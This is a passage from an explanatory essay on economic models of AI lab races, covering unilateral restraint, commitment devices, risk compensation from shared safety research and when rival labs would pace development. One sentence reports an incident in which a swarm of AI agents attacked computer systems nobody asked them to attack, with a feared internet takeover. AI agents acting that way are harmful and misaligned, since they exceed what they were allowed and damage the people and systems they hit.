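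I think this is a serious problem for the idea that the world is safer when responsible people have a powerful lab. But every lab in the model wants to win, and cares about safety only because a disaster would hurt it. Jensen and colleagues point out that their reasoning wouldn't apply to a lab that cared only about safety. Such a lab could use the subsidy for safety alone and give its rival no reason to hurry, though it would find it hard to be the strong commercial competitor that Amodei says has influence.

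### One restrained lab among three

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tests caution more directly. In its main scenario, three labs each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab instead commits to 0.06%, the pace the three would choose if they had to agree on one, the other two cut their share to 35% and the risk falls to 57%.

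This is a real improvement, but if all three labs spent only 0.06% on capability research, the risk would be 6%. One lab has given up nearly all of its capability research and achieved only 27% of the improvement that a common rule would, because the other two labs are still competing with each other. The proportion is similar for milder restraint (28% if the lab spends 5% on capability research, and 30% if it spends 10%).

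"Caution" here only means going slowly, since the restrained lab puts the same 5% of its computing power into safety research as the others.

#### When do the others slow down?

It depends on how much of a lab's future is riding on the contest. Write Π for the commercial prize and B for what a lab is worth without it, if there is no catastrophe. When one of N identical labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if

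Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller than that. If the two sides are equal, they don't react.

One lab's restraint improves the other labs' odds of winning. This gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, so they are more willing to wait. But if there are at least three labs, it also makes a head start more useful, because a head start raises a lab's chance of winning by more when that chance is near one half than when it is near one third. The first effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with B.

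The right-hand side is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. So with two labs, restraint by one always makes the other slow down. In the main scenario there are three labs and Π/B is exactly 3, so the others would ignore a little restraint and slow down only in response to a lot. With four labs and the same prize, a little restraint would make the others want to go faster, but in this scenario they are already going as fast as they can.

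The new lab increases the number of competitors, N, by joining, which makes its rivals less likely to follow the good example its founder hopes to set.

#### Comparing the restrained lab with no lab

To find out whether a cautious lab should join, we need to compare the 57% with the risk without that lab, which was 53% in the two-lab race from the last section. The 75% is the risk when a third lab does join and races like the others. The comparison below combines two sets of results that the paper reports separately.

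| Labs in the race | Research share of the two racing labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 53% |
| The same two, plus one at 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| The same two, plus one at 5% | 44% | 65% |
| The same two, plus one at 10% | 46% | 68% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |

An ordinary third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, while the most restrained one adds 4. So caution removes most of the harm of joining, but not all of it.

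In the model, a third lab that does almost no capability research can make the other two triple theirs. Much of this comes from the assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of labs. When the third lab enters, each of the others counts only a third of the danger from going faster, instead of half, so it races harder even if the newcomer hardly moves. In reality, a new lab's entry doesn't make the existing labs' systems less dangerous.

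The paper's other version, in which each lab brings a fixed amount of danger, avoids this problem. A rough calculation from its formulas puts the risk at about 55% with two labs, which here spend about 34% on capability research even without a third. The restrained newcomer raises the risk by only one or two percentage points, so it is close to harmless, though it still doesn't help.

But a lab at 0.06% is hardly a competitor. It would take 69 months to get through the takeoff period, compared with about 20 for its rivals. Anthropic's original argument was that good safety research needs the most capable models, so a lab doing that research can't fall four years behind. At 10%, the lab would take about 28 months, roughly ten more than its rivals. That is a lot of restraint, and it still leaves the risk 13 to 15 points higher than if the lab had never joined, depending on which two-lab figure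 we use.

### Can a promise to be careful change the race?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about caution. They found that commitment devices, which tie a firm to a slower and safer course, can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them, including the firm that made the commitment, can end up better off.

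This doesn't really contradict the result for one restrained lab among three, where the rivals also slowed down, from 50% to 35%. A commitment by a firm that is already racing can make the race safer, even if the race would have been safer still without that firm.

A promise of caution is hard to make convincing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to go at the common pace would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again. Real promises can also have conditions that weaken them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed its promise to delay a dangerous model, which now applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. This may be sensible for Anthropic, since a lab loses less by being careful when it is ahead. But a rival can end the delay by catching up,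 so the promise gives the rival little reason to slow down.

If one lab can't make a believable promise alone, it can ask for rules that bind everyone. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that a company may support such rules partly because they relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A cautious lab that helps bring about a common rule could therefore do much more good than its own restraint would. But this benefit comes from lobbying, so the lab adds to it only if it is more persuasive than the same people would have been without a lab.

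Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also studied an entrant that is cautious by design. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the overall outcome, partly because private firms become more careful in response. They claim this benefit only for some environments. Their result is probably the best support in these models for the idea that a cautious newcomer can help. But a government can fund a project that never wins anything, while a private lab has to keep its investors and customers, so its rivals have more reason to doubt that it will stay slow.

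### What if fear makes the cautious lab race harder?

In the models discussed so far, the cautious lab goes slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a lab hurries because it thinks its rivals are reckless.

The model has two competitors. Whoever deploys AGI first takes the whole prize, V, if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both competitors lose D. Deploying also costs I. The leader's expected payoff is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so a competitor prefers to lead if V > I/π.

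Take the made-up values I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.8. A competitor would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But leading has a positive expected payoff, including the risk of catastrophe, only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. The suicide region from the last section lies between these two values.

Now suppose that one lab still thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe, but gives its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first now looks worse than before, and this adds an extra term to the gain from leading:

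D(π_self − π_rival)

The paper calls this the saviour premium. Here it is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so the lab would rather go first for any prize, however small. The premium also grows with D, so the labs most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race.

This is the same term as d(σ₁ − σ₂) in the payoffs of Jensen and colleagues. The cautious lab speeds up here because it thinks the other lab isn't safe, whereas the rival in their model slowed down because it thought the other lab was.

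*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples of people who justify speed in this way. Amodei would probably object, since he has rejected the suggestion that he thinks only he can build AI safely. But if several labs each believe they are the safest, most of them must be wrong.

Whether a safer lab should deploy first depends on how much safety it gives up to do so. In the model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, τ, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how fast the lab learns. Suppose the cautious lab learns at a rate of 0.05 a month and its rival at 0.04. After 36 months, the cautious lab's system has an 83% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 76% chance. If the cautious lab deploys after 24 months to be sure of winning, its chance is only 70%, which is worse than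 letting the rival win at 36. In this example, the cautious lab can deploy up to about seven months early and still be safer than its rival would be at 36 months.

The trap also depends on the labs disagreeing about which of them is safer. If the rival agreed that the cautious lab was safer, the rival's premium would be negative, and with the numbers above it would rather follow unless the prize was worth more than about 29. The cautious lab could then take its time. So the danger is greatest when each lab trusts itself more than the other, or when the rival doesn't believe in the risk at all.

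There are good reasons not to take the model too literally. It has two competitors who would suffer equally from a catastrophe and can't choose how much to invest in safety. More importantly, when it compares leading with following, it assumes somebody deploys at that moment either way. If the rival would have waited another year, holding back would give both labs another year of safety research. A cautious lab that overestimates how soon its rivals will deploy can therefore convince itself to deploy first and start the rush it feared.

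## What happens when safety becomes cheaper for every lab?

The newcomers so far have published nothing. Suppose one of them finds a way to make AI systems much safer with little loss of performance, and publishes the method. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this case in 2022. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), introduces their model with a puzzle in which every company learns of the breakthrough, but several years later the systems they deploy are just as risky as before.

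Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* reports that when safety became cheaper for every company in the model, they used the extra safety to build stronger systems.

### Up to a new curve, then down along it

On a graph with performance along the bottom and safety up the side, a curve marks the best combinations a lab can achieve. It slopes downwards because stronger systems are harder to make safe. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve. If labs kept performance the same, they would move straight up to the new curve and be safer. But they can also move down the new curve towards higher performance, which gives up some or all of the added safety. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called **risk compensation**.

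A made-up example shows how labs can use up the entire safety gain by raising performance. Two labs can each build a system with a performance of 10, which has a 90% chance of being safe, or 12, which has an 80% chance. A lab's chance of winning depends on its share of total performance, as in Jensen and colleagues' model, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The prize is worth 1, and a disaster costs each lab 0.3. Both labs choose 10, because moving to 12 would raise a lab's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, which doesn't make up for the ten-point drop in safety.

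Now a breakthrough makes the weaker system 95% safe and the stronger one 90% safe. If both labs stay at 10, the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 5%, and each lab's expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.46. But moving to 12 now lowers safety by only five percentage points, and a lab that moves alone has an expected payoff of 0.47. Both labs have this incentive, so both move. Each again wins half the time with a system that is 90% safe, so its expected payoff returns to 0.42.

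A lab without a rival would have stayed at 10 in this example, since it would win anyway. Competition strengthens risk compensation because each lab hopes to use the extra safety to gain an advantage, even though the advantages cancel out once every lab does this. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation can also be a problem without competition, especially if other people bear much of the harm and nobody regulates the technology.

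### Racing drivers and ordinary drivers

The idea predates concern about AI. Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* compared the number of lives that car safety devices should have saved with the actual change in the death rate on American roads. It found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after safety regulation began. The finding was controversial. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants, a benefit Peltzman thought had been offset by more deaths among people outside the cars.

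Ordinary accident statistics combine too many factors to show easily whether safer cars lead to more reckless driving, so Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used data from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, also used NASCAR data and found strong evidence that a major safety rule had led to more accidents on the track. The rule had also increased the danger to spectators and pit crews, who were not protected by the safer cars.

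Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, suggests that racing drivers compensate more for safer vehicles than other people do because they are holding back more. A racing driver who goes slightly faster can be much more likely to win, so fear of a crash may be the main thing keeping the speed down. A commuter or an airline pilot who ignored safety would save only a few minutes, so making the vehicle safer changes their behaviour less.

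By the same reasoning, labs should compensate most in decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found these races to be the most dangerous. But car racing is only an analogy, and nobody has measured how much AI labs compensate. Measuring this would be hard because a lab may take a year or more to build the stronger system that a safety method made acceptable. Trammell mentions one possible instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, so it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

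### The performance limit

Labs can't trade safety for performance indefinitely, because at some point a stronger system is impossible or far too expensive to build, however safe it would be. Once labs reach this **performance limit**, any further safety improvement reduces the risk.

In the example, suppose nobody can build a system stronger than 12. The first breakthrough took both labs from 10 to 12 and left the risk at 10%. If a second breakthrough makes the stronger system 95% safe, the labs can't move to an even stronger one, so the risk falls to 5%.

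The main result of the safety-performance tradeoff model is that total safety can stay flat for a while as researchers get better at making strong systems safe, because labs take the whole benefit as performance. Safety starts to rise only when labs reach the limit. A series of modest papers could therefore appear to achieve nothing until one more raised total safety, even though the earlier papers contributed to that rise.

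Modeling Cooperation concludes that shared safety work may help most when companies care little about safety. Two labs that thought there was no danger would have chosen 12 from the start, when it was only 80% safe. The first breakthrough would then have cut their risk from 20% to 10%, whereas it did not lower the risk for the two more careful labs.

This is encouraging for a cautious lab with reckless rivals, but it makes parts of a race to the top work against each other. If the lab also persuades its rivals to take safety seriously, they will probably hold back more, and risk compensation will then offset more of the benefit of its published research. The gain from their new caution may still be much larger than this loss, but the two benefits aren't independent, so they can't simply be added together.

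The model assumes that a safety breakthrough makes reckless rivals' systems safer at their current level of performance. But if using the method takes extra staff or computing power, a lab that doesn't believe in the danger may not adopt it.

The model does not include the possibility that a safety improvement encourages researchers to develop technology that raises the limit on how strong labs' systems can be. If this happens, Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation, though less than when labs are far below the limit.

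### Can better safety make the total risk higher?

In some versions of the tradeoff model, a safety breakthrough leaves total risk higher than if nobody had made the discovery. This happens only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the rule that decides the winner has one particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation calls both conditions quite restrictive and thinks the result is very unlikely to apply in practice.

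Three of the model's five creators take the possibility more seriously in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper about two states racing to use a dangerous new technology. The important difference between the models is that these states can wait.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every round it has some chance of moving up a level. At the third level, the technology always works and is perfectly safe. Before that, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or do nothing for now. The more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

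In one example from Stafford and colleagues, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts at the second level while the other starts at the first. Each use of a weaker, better-understood version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The table varies the danger of using the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues report what the states do, and the last column comes from solving their model with the same numbers.

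| Danger each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if they draw level, both use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both use the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 8% | Both always use the most powerful version | 9% |

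When the danger of the powerful version is 22%, the states are frightened enough to wait, and usually one of them reaches the safe level before anything goes wrong. Reducing the danger to 16% makes the technology just safe enough to use, and the chance that the race ends in disaster quadruples. Further reductions lower that chance, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. But even if the danger falls almost to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the overall risk is still about 5%, slightly higher than when the danger was 22% and the states waited.

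In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call it a "dangerous valley" problem when a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to be good for society.

The pattern is fairly robust within this kind of model. Stafford and colleagues prove that it can occur when neither state is ahead, and find it by computation when one is. It also holds when there are more than two competitors, when a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it, and when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. More hostile states use the powerful version even when it is more dangerous, so safety improvements start to help sooner. This supports the conclusion that shared safety work does the most good among rivals who would have rushed ahead anyway.

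One proposal is that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or make a weaker version of the technology safer so that states prefer it. Holding back results would conflict with the strategy of a lab that expects to do good by publishing everything.

This warning probably doesn't apply to most of what labs publish today. The states in this model are deciding whether to use a weapon at all, whereas AI companies release a new system every few months and don't usually respond to danger by holding one back for years. If they would release a system anyway, they are in the bottom half of the table, where making it safer helps. The warning matters more for a future system that every lab is afraid to deploy, since a partial solution to its dangers could be worse than none.

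### How much of the gain do labs give back?

Trammell uses a simpler model to show where these different results come from. It has only one lab, which chooses how capable to make its AI after other people have done the safety work. Write C for capability and S for the amount of safety work. The chance of surviving without a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is the mathematical constant. If all goes well, the lab gets C + k, and if there is a catastrophe it gets nothing. The number k measures how much better the lab thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. It is zero if the lab thinks they are equally bad, and positive if it would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, which is presumably more common.

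The lab wants the highest value of e^(−C/S) × (C + k), so it chooses

C = S − k

or no dangerous capability at all if S is less than k. When k is zero, twice as much safety work leads to exactly twice as much capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. When k is positive, capability rises by a larger proportion than safety work does, so the chance of survival falls.

A performance limit changes this. The next table adds one at a capability of 3.

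| Safety work | Capability if k = 0 | Survival if k = 0 | Capability if k = 1 | Survival if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 3 | 69% |

In the last two columns, safety work first makes things worse and then better. Trammell thinks aviation went through something similar. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer.

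The formula for survival assumes that doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk, which tends to encourage the lab to build more capable models. A method that makes today's models much safer but doesn't work on stronger ones has the opposite effect, because the lab would lose that protection by going further. Modeling Cooperation also lists safety insights that don't scale with performance as one kind that can reduce risk.

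Anthropic wants safety methods that will still work on much more capable systems, and methods of this kind lead to the most risk compensation. They can still be a good choice, because if strong systems are coming anyway, somebody has to know how to make them safe. Trammell adds that safety work on systems still years away is less likely to duplicate what others are doing.

The effect on risk also depends on which labs can use the method. Modeling Cooperation finds that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk, and that helping the laggard can also reduce it when the leader is already at its limit. Publishing a method makes it available to both, but one that needs a lot of computing power may in practice help only the leaders.

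Labs respond to the danger they perceive, so their beliefs about a safety method matter as much as how well it works. If they think a method removes half the danger when it removes only a tenth, they may take on more new risk than the method removed. A lab that publishes safety research therefore has a practical reason to be frank about what its methods can't do.

#### Are labs holding back at all?

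Risk compensation can be large only if fear of a catastrophe is keeping labs well below what they could otherwise achieve. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that this wasn't happening, and might never happen, because the world could go at nearly full speed until it reached success or disaster. Safety work would then be good in the straightforward way. The reader added that much safety work also helps people agree on how large the danger is, which should restrain labs that would otherwise underestimate it.

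In 2024, when models were far less capable than they are now, Trammell mostly agreed about the present, but expected the situation to change once labs could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks. If he is right, labs at first take little extra risk in response to safety research published early, but may take much more in response to the same research as the stakes rise.

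These models also assume that a lab weighs safety against performance and picks the best mix. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this assumption fits some situations well and others badly. How much a safety measure reduces usefulness helps to predict whether the measure is politically feasible, but may explain less than half of its feasibility. Where other considerations matter more, a lab may ignore a safety method that barely reduces usefulness, or adopt one without becoming any more reckless.

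### About a quarter to a third, in one calibrated race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the offset using the takeoff scenario in which three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The **safety yield** is the safety knowledge gained from a month of safety research. At the baseline yield, a year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If the yield is 25% higher, a year cuts it to about 27%.

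A published method that raises the yield of safety research by 25% at all three labs would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%.

The labs speed up because there is less danger left to avoid. A lab still wants an 8.3% reduction in hazard before it will accept another month of delay, but at the old speed an extra month now reduces the hazard by slightly less than that. So the labs raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, which shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 17.

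The paper also tests what happens when every lab has to spend more of its computing power on safety. The table compares the two changes. For the higher safety shares, the risk at unchanged speed is calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Change for all three labs | Risk at unchanged speed | Capability research after labs respond | Risk after labs respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
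| None | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| Safety yield up by a quarter | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| Safety yield up by half | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Safety yield doubled | 32% | 95% (the most possible) | 44% | 29% |
| Safety share from 5% to 10% | 65% | 59% | 68% | 25% |
| Safety share from 5% to 25% | 46% | 75% (the most possible) | 54% | 26% |

In every row, labs give back between a quarter and a third of the gain by going faster. They give back a smaller share when the yield doubles than when it rises by half, because they reach the performance limit and have no computing power left to move into capability research.

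Doubling the yield of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe more than using five times as much computing power on it. Because of diminishing returns, the extra computing power makes labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast. But neither change comes close to what labs could achieve by also agreeing on a slower pace. If labs use 25% of their computing power for safety and follow a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

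The offset is only partial in this model, though it was complete in the other examples, because the labs are all heading for the same level of capability and choose only how soon to get there. They can't respond to better safety by building a more dangerous final system. Going faster also gives them less time to learn about safety, and this loss grows as they speed up. In the one-lab model, by contrast, extra safety work lets the lab add as much capability as it likes until it reaches the limit.

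The true offset could be larger than a third, because the model fixes each lab's safety share. In the model, a lab that gets useful research for free can't cut its own safety team and spend the money on something else. Trammell calls such cuts crowding out, and treats them as separate from risk compensation because a lab may cut its safety team without making its AI any more capable.

The labs' response can also add to the safety gain instead of offsetting it. Suppose the safety yield starts a quarter below the baseline. The labs then learn so little from a month of delay that none of them thinks it worth waiting, and they put all the computing power they can into capability research, with an 89% chance of catastrophe. Raising the yield to the baseline would reduce this to 81% if they kept going at that speed, but it also makes waiting worthwhile, so they slow down and the risk falls to 75%.

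## Can faster shared safety progress make labs willing to pause?

In the calibrated race, better safety research sometimes made labs slow down a little. In September 2026, two economists published a model of whether labs would go further and wait for safety research to catch up before building anything stronger. They were responding to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive.

### The call to pace the frontier

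Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called for labs to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

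His plan has three steps. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Labs in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, for which they would need government support. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't depend on anyone else.

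The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

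At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to work out when, if ever, companies that care about profit would slow down without a government making them.

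### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is its past speed added up over time, measured in years, so a year at full speed adds one unit. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm.

A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh allow the risk of disaster to grow as the frontier gets further above the threshold.

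Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, and development costs nothing.

**Racing** means going at speed 1, and **pausing** means stopping. **Pacing** is in between. A firm on the threshold goes at speed g, so that it never rises above the threshold. Amodei uses the word in much the same way, to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe rather than halting progress.

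If a lab publishes an alignment method that everyone can use, the threshold might rise faster, which would mean a higher g. This reading goes beyond the paper, where neither firm can change g. The model can show how firms would behave at different values of g, but not how much research it would take to raise g.

### When is joint pacing worth more than joint racing?

The simplest case has the same hazard, λ₀, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the two firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, they never risk a disaster, and their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Measured in years of current profit, the two plans are worth:

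pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ₀)

Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing if

λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the hazard the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. When safety research moves faster, pacing firms can move faster too, so they give up less growth. If α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, joint pacing is worth at least as much as not pacing once the hazard reaches 0.10 a year. If g rises to 0.75, that threshold falls to 0.05 a year.

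A hazard of 0.08 a year is below the first of these cutoffs. Firms racing at that hazard would have a 55% chance of a disaster within ten years, but would still expect to earn more by racing than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about some of the harm to others.

### Why firms may race even when both would rather pace

This comparison assumes that both firms act alike. To find out what each firm would choose, Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria. In these, a firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, and neither firm could do better from any position by changing its strategy alone.

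The paper studies two sets of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race when they are below the threshold, pace when they are on it, and pause when they are somewhat above it, but race if they are so far above it that waiting is not worthwhile. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader chooses its best response, which could be to wait immediately, to race a little further and then wait, or never to wait.

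With a constant hazard, there are three regions:

- **Only racing**, if λ₀ < (1 − g)(α − β). The racing profile is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium of this kind do firms that are level on the threshold pace forever.
- **Both**, if (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ₀ ≤ (1 − g)α. Each profile is an equilibrium.
- **Only pacing**, if λ₀ > (1 − g)α. The pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile isn't.

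If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

The lower cutoff is the same as in the payoff comparison, but the upper one is higher because it applies to a leader that slows down alone. That leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slowed down too, the leader would get (1 − g)β of that back, because the rival would take less of its profit. If the rival always races, the leader gets nothing back, so slowing down is worthwhile only when the hazard is larger.

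The next table uses the made-up values α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

| Hazard a year above the threshold | g = 0.5 (cutoffs 0.10 and 0.25) | g = 0.75 (cutoffs 0.05 and 0.125) | g = 0.9 (cutoffs 0.02 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Only racing | Only racing | Both |
| 0.08 | Only racing | Both | Only pacing |
| 0.15 | Both | Only pacing | Only pacing |
| 0.30 | Only pacing | Only pacing | Only pacing |

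Reading across a row shows how faster safety progress could help. At a hazard of 0.08, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 makes pacing possible, and raising it to 0.9 rules out permanent racing as an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.03, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 doesn't change what the firms do.

In the middle region, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead and on the threshold. Pacing until the rival catches up is worthwhile for the leader if the two firms then pace together. If the rival would keep racing, the leader races too, because its payoff is 0.3448 when it races at once and 0.3396 when it slows down first.

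Each firm can help sustain the better equilibrium by threatening to race forever once either firm stops pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that no threat can sustain permanent pacing when racing together would be worth more to the firms. For some values in the middle region, both firms could earn more by taking turns racing past the threshold, even when pacing is an equilibrium. Taking turns this way is dangerous for everyone else.

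In 2026, the heads of several labs said publicly that they wanted to slow down but didn't want to do it alone, which seems to fit the middle region. This is weak evidence, because a company that preferred to race would have reasons to say the same thing, and nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real labs.

### How long would they wait?

Suppose two firms are level with each other and already above the threshold. In the pacing profile, they stop if safety research will catch up soon enough. With α and β as before, a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15, the paper's formulas imply that they would pause for up to about one year when g is 0.5 and up to about two years when g is 0.75. The threshold also rises further during the longer pause, so they would wait even if they were about 1.5 units above it, compared with 0.5 units when g is 0.5.

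Faster safety progress therefore makes firms willing to wait longer and also shortens the wait needed. But firms keep racing if safety research is too far behind, so progress that comes late may not stop them.

The model also assumes that the threshold rises just as fast while both firms are paused. Amodei argues that this would not have been true in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If safety researchers instead need ever stronger models to make progress, g would fall during a pause and waiting would achieve less than the model predicts.

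#### Some safety research could make pacing harder

A single discovery might raise the threshold once without making it rise faster afterwards. Firms that had been pacing would then race up to the new threshold and start pacing again. If g is 0.5 and the threshold jumps by half a unit, they can race for a year. This risk compensation is harmless here because the firms never exceed the threshold. To produce a lasting increase in g, a lab would have to keep publishing or make other people's safety research more productive.

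Other research might reduce the hazard above the threshold, so that a system nobody fully understands is less likely to cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower hazard makes racing more attractive, much as it could in Stafford and colleagues' model. With g at 0.5 and the values used above, two firms facing a hazard of 0.12 could be pacing safely. If a published method cuts the hazard to 0.08, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and the chance of a disaster within ten years could rise from zero to 55%. But if the firms were already racing, the method would cut that chance from 70% to 55%.

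A method that lets labs build stronger systems without danger supports pacing, but one that makes reckless development less deadly can undermine it. Much real research probably does both.

### What if safety research almost keeps up?

With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so any positive hazard would rule out the racing profile once g is close enough to 1. This result depends on the full hazard appearing as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold.

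It might be more realistic for the hazard to start at zero at the threshold, with each unit above it adding κ to the yearly hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that the cutoffs for κ then fall towards positive limits as the speed of safety progress approaches the maximum speed of development. If κ is small enough, the racing equilibrium therefore remains however close the two speeds get.

This happens because faster safety progress means firms give up less by pacing but also face less danger by racing, since they pull away from the threshold more slowly. With the numbers above, racing remains an equilibrium at any g if κ is below 0.05, and permanent joint pacing is never an equilibrium if κ is below 0.02.

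The race does become much safer, however. If κ is 0.03 and both firms race from the threshold for ten years, the chance of a disaster falls from 53% when g is 0.5 to 7% when g is 0.95. But in the constant-hazard case, a higher g doesn't reduce the risk for firms that keep racing above the threshold. Shared research can therefore reduce risk even if nobody slows down, but how much depends on whether a small step beyond what researchers understand is much less dangerous than a large one.

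### Hidden progress

So far, each firm could see how capable the other was. Real labs have stronger models internally than the ones they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. In this version, a model brings in profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once a firm deploys it.

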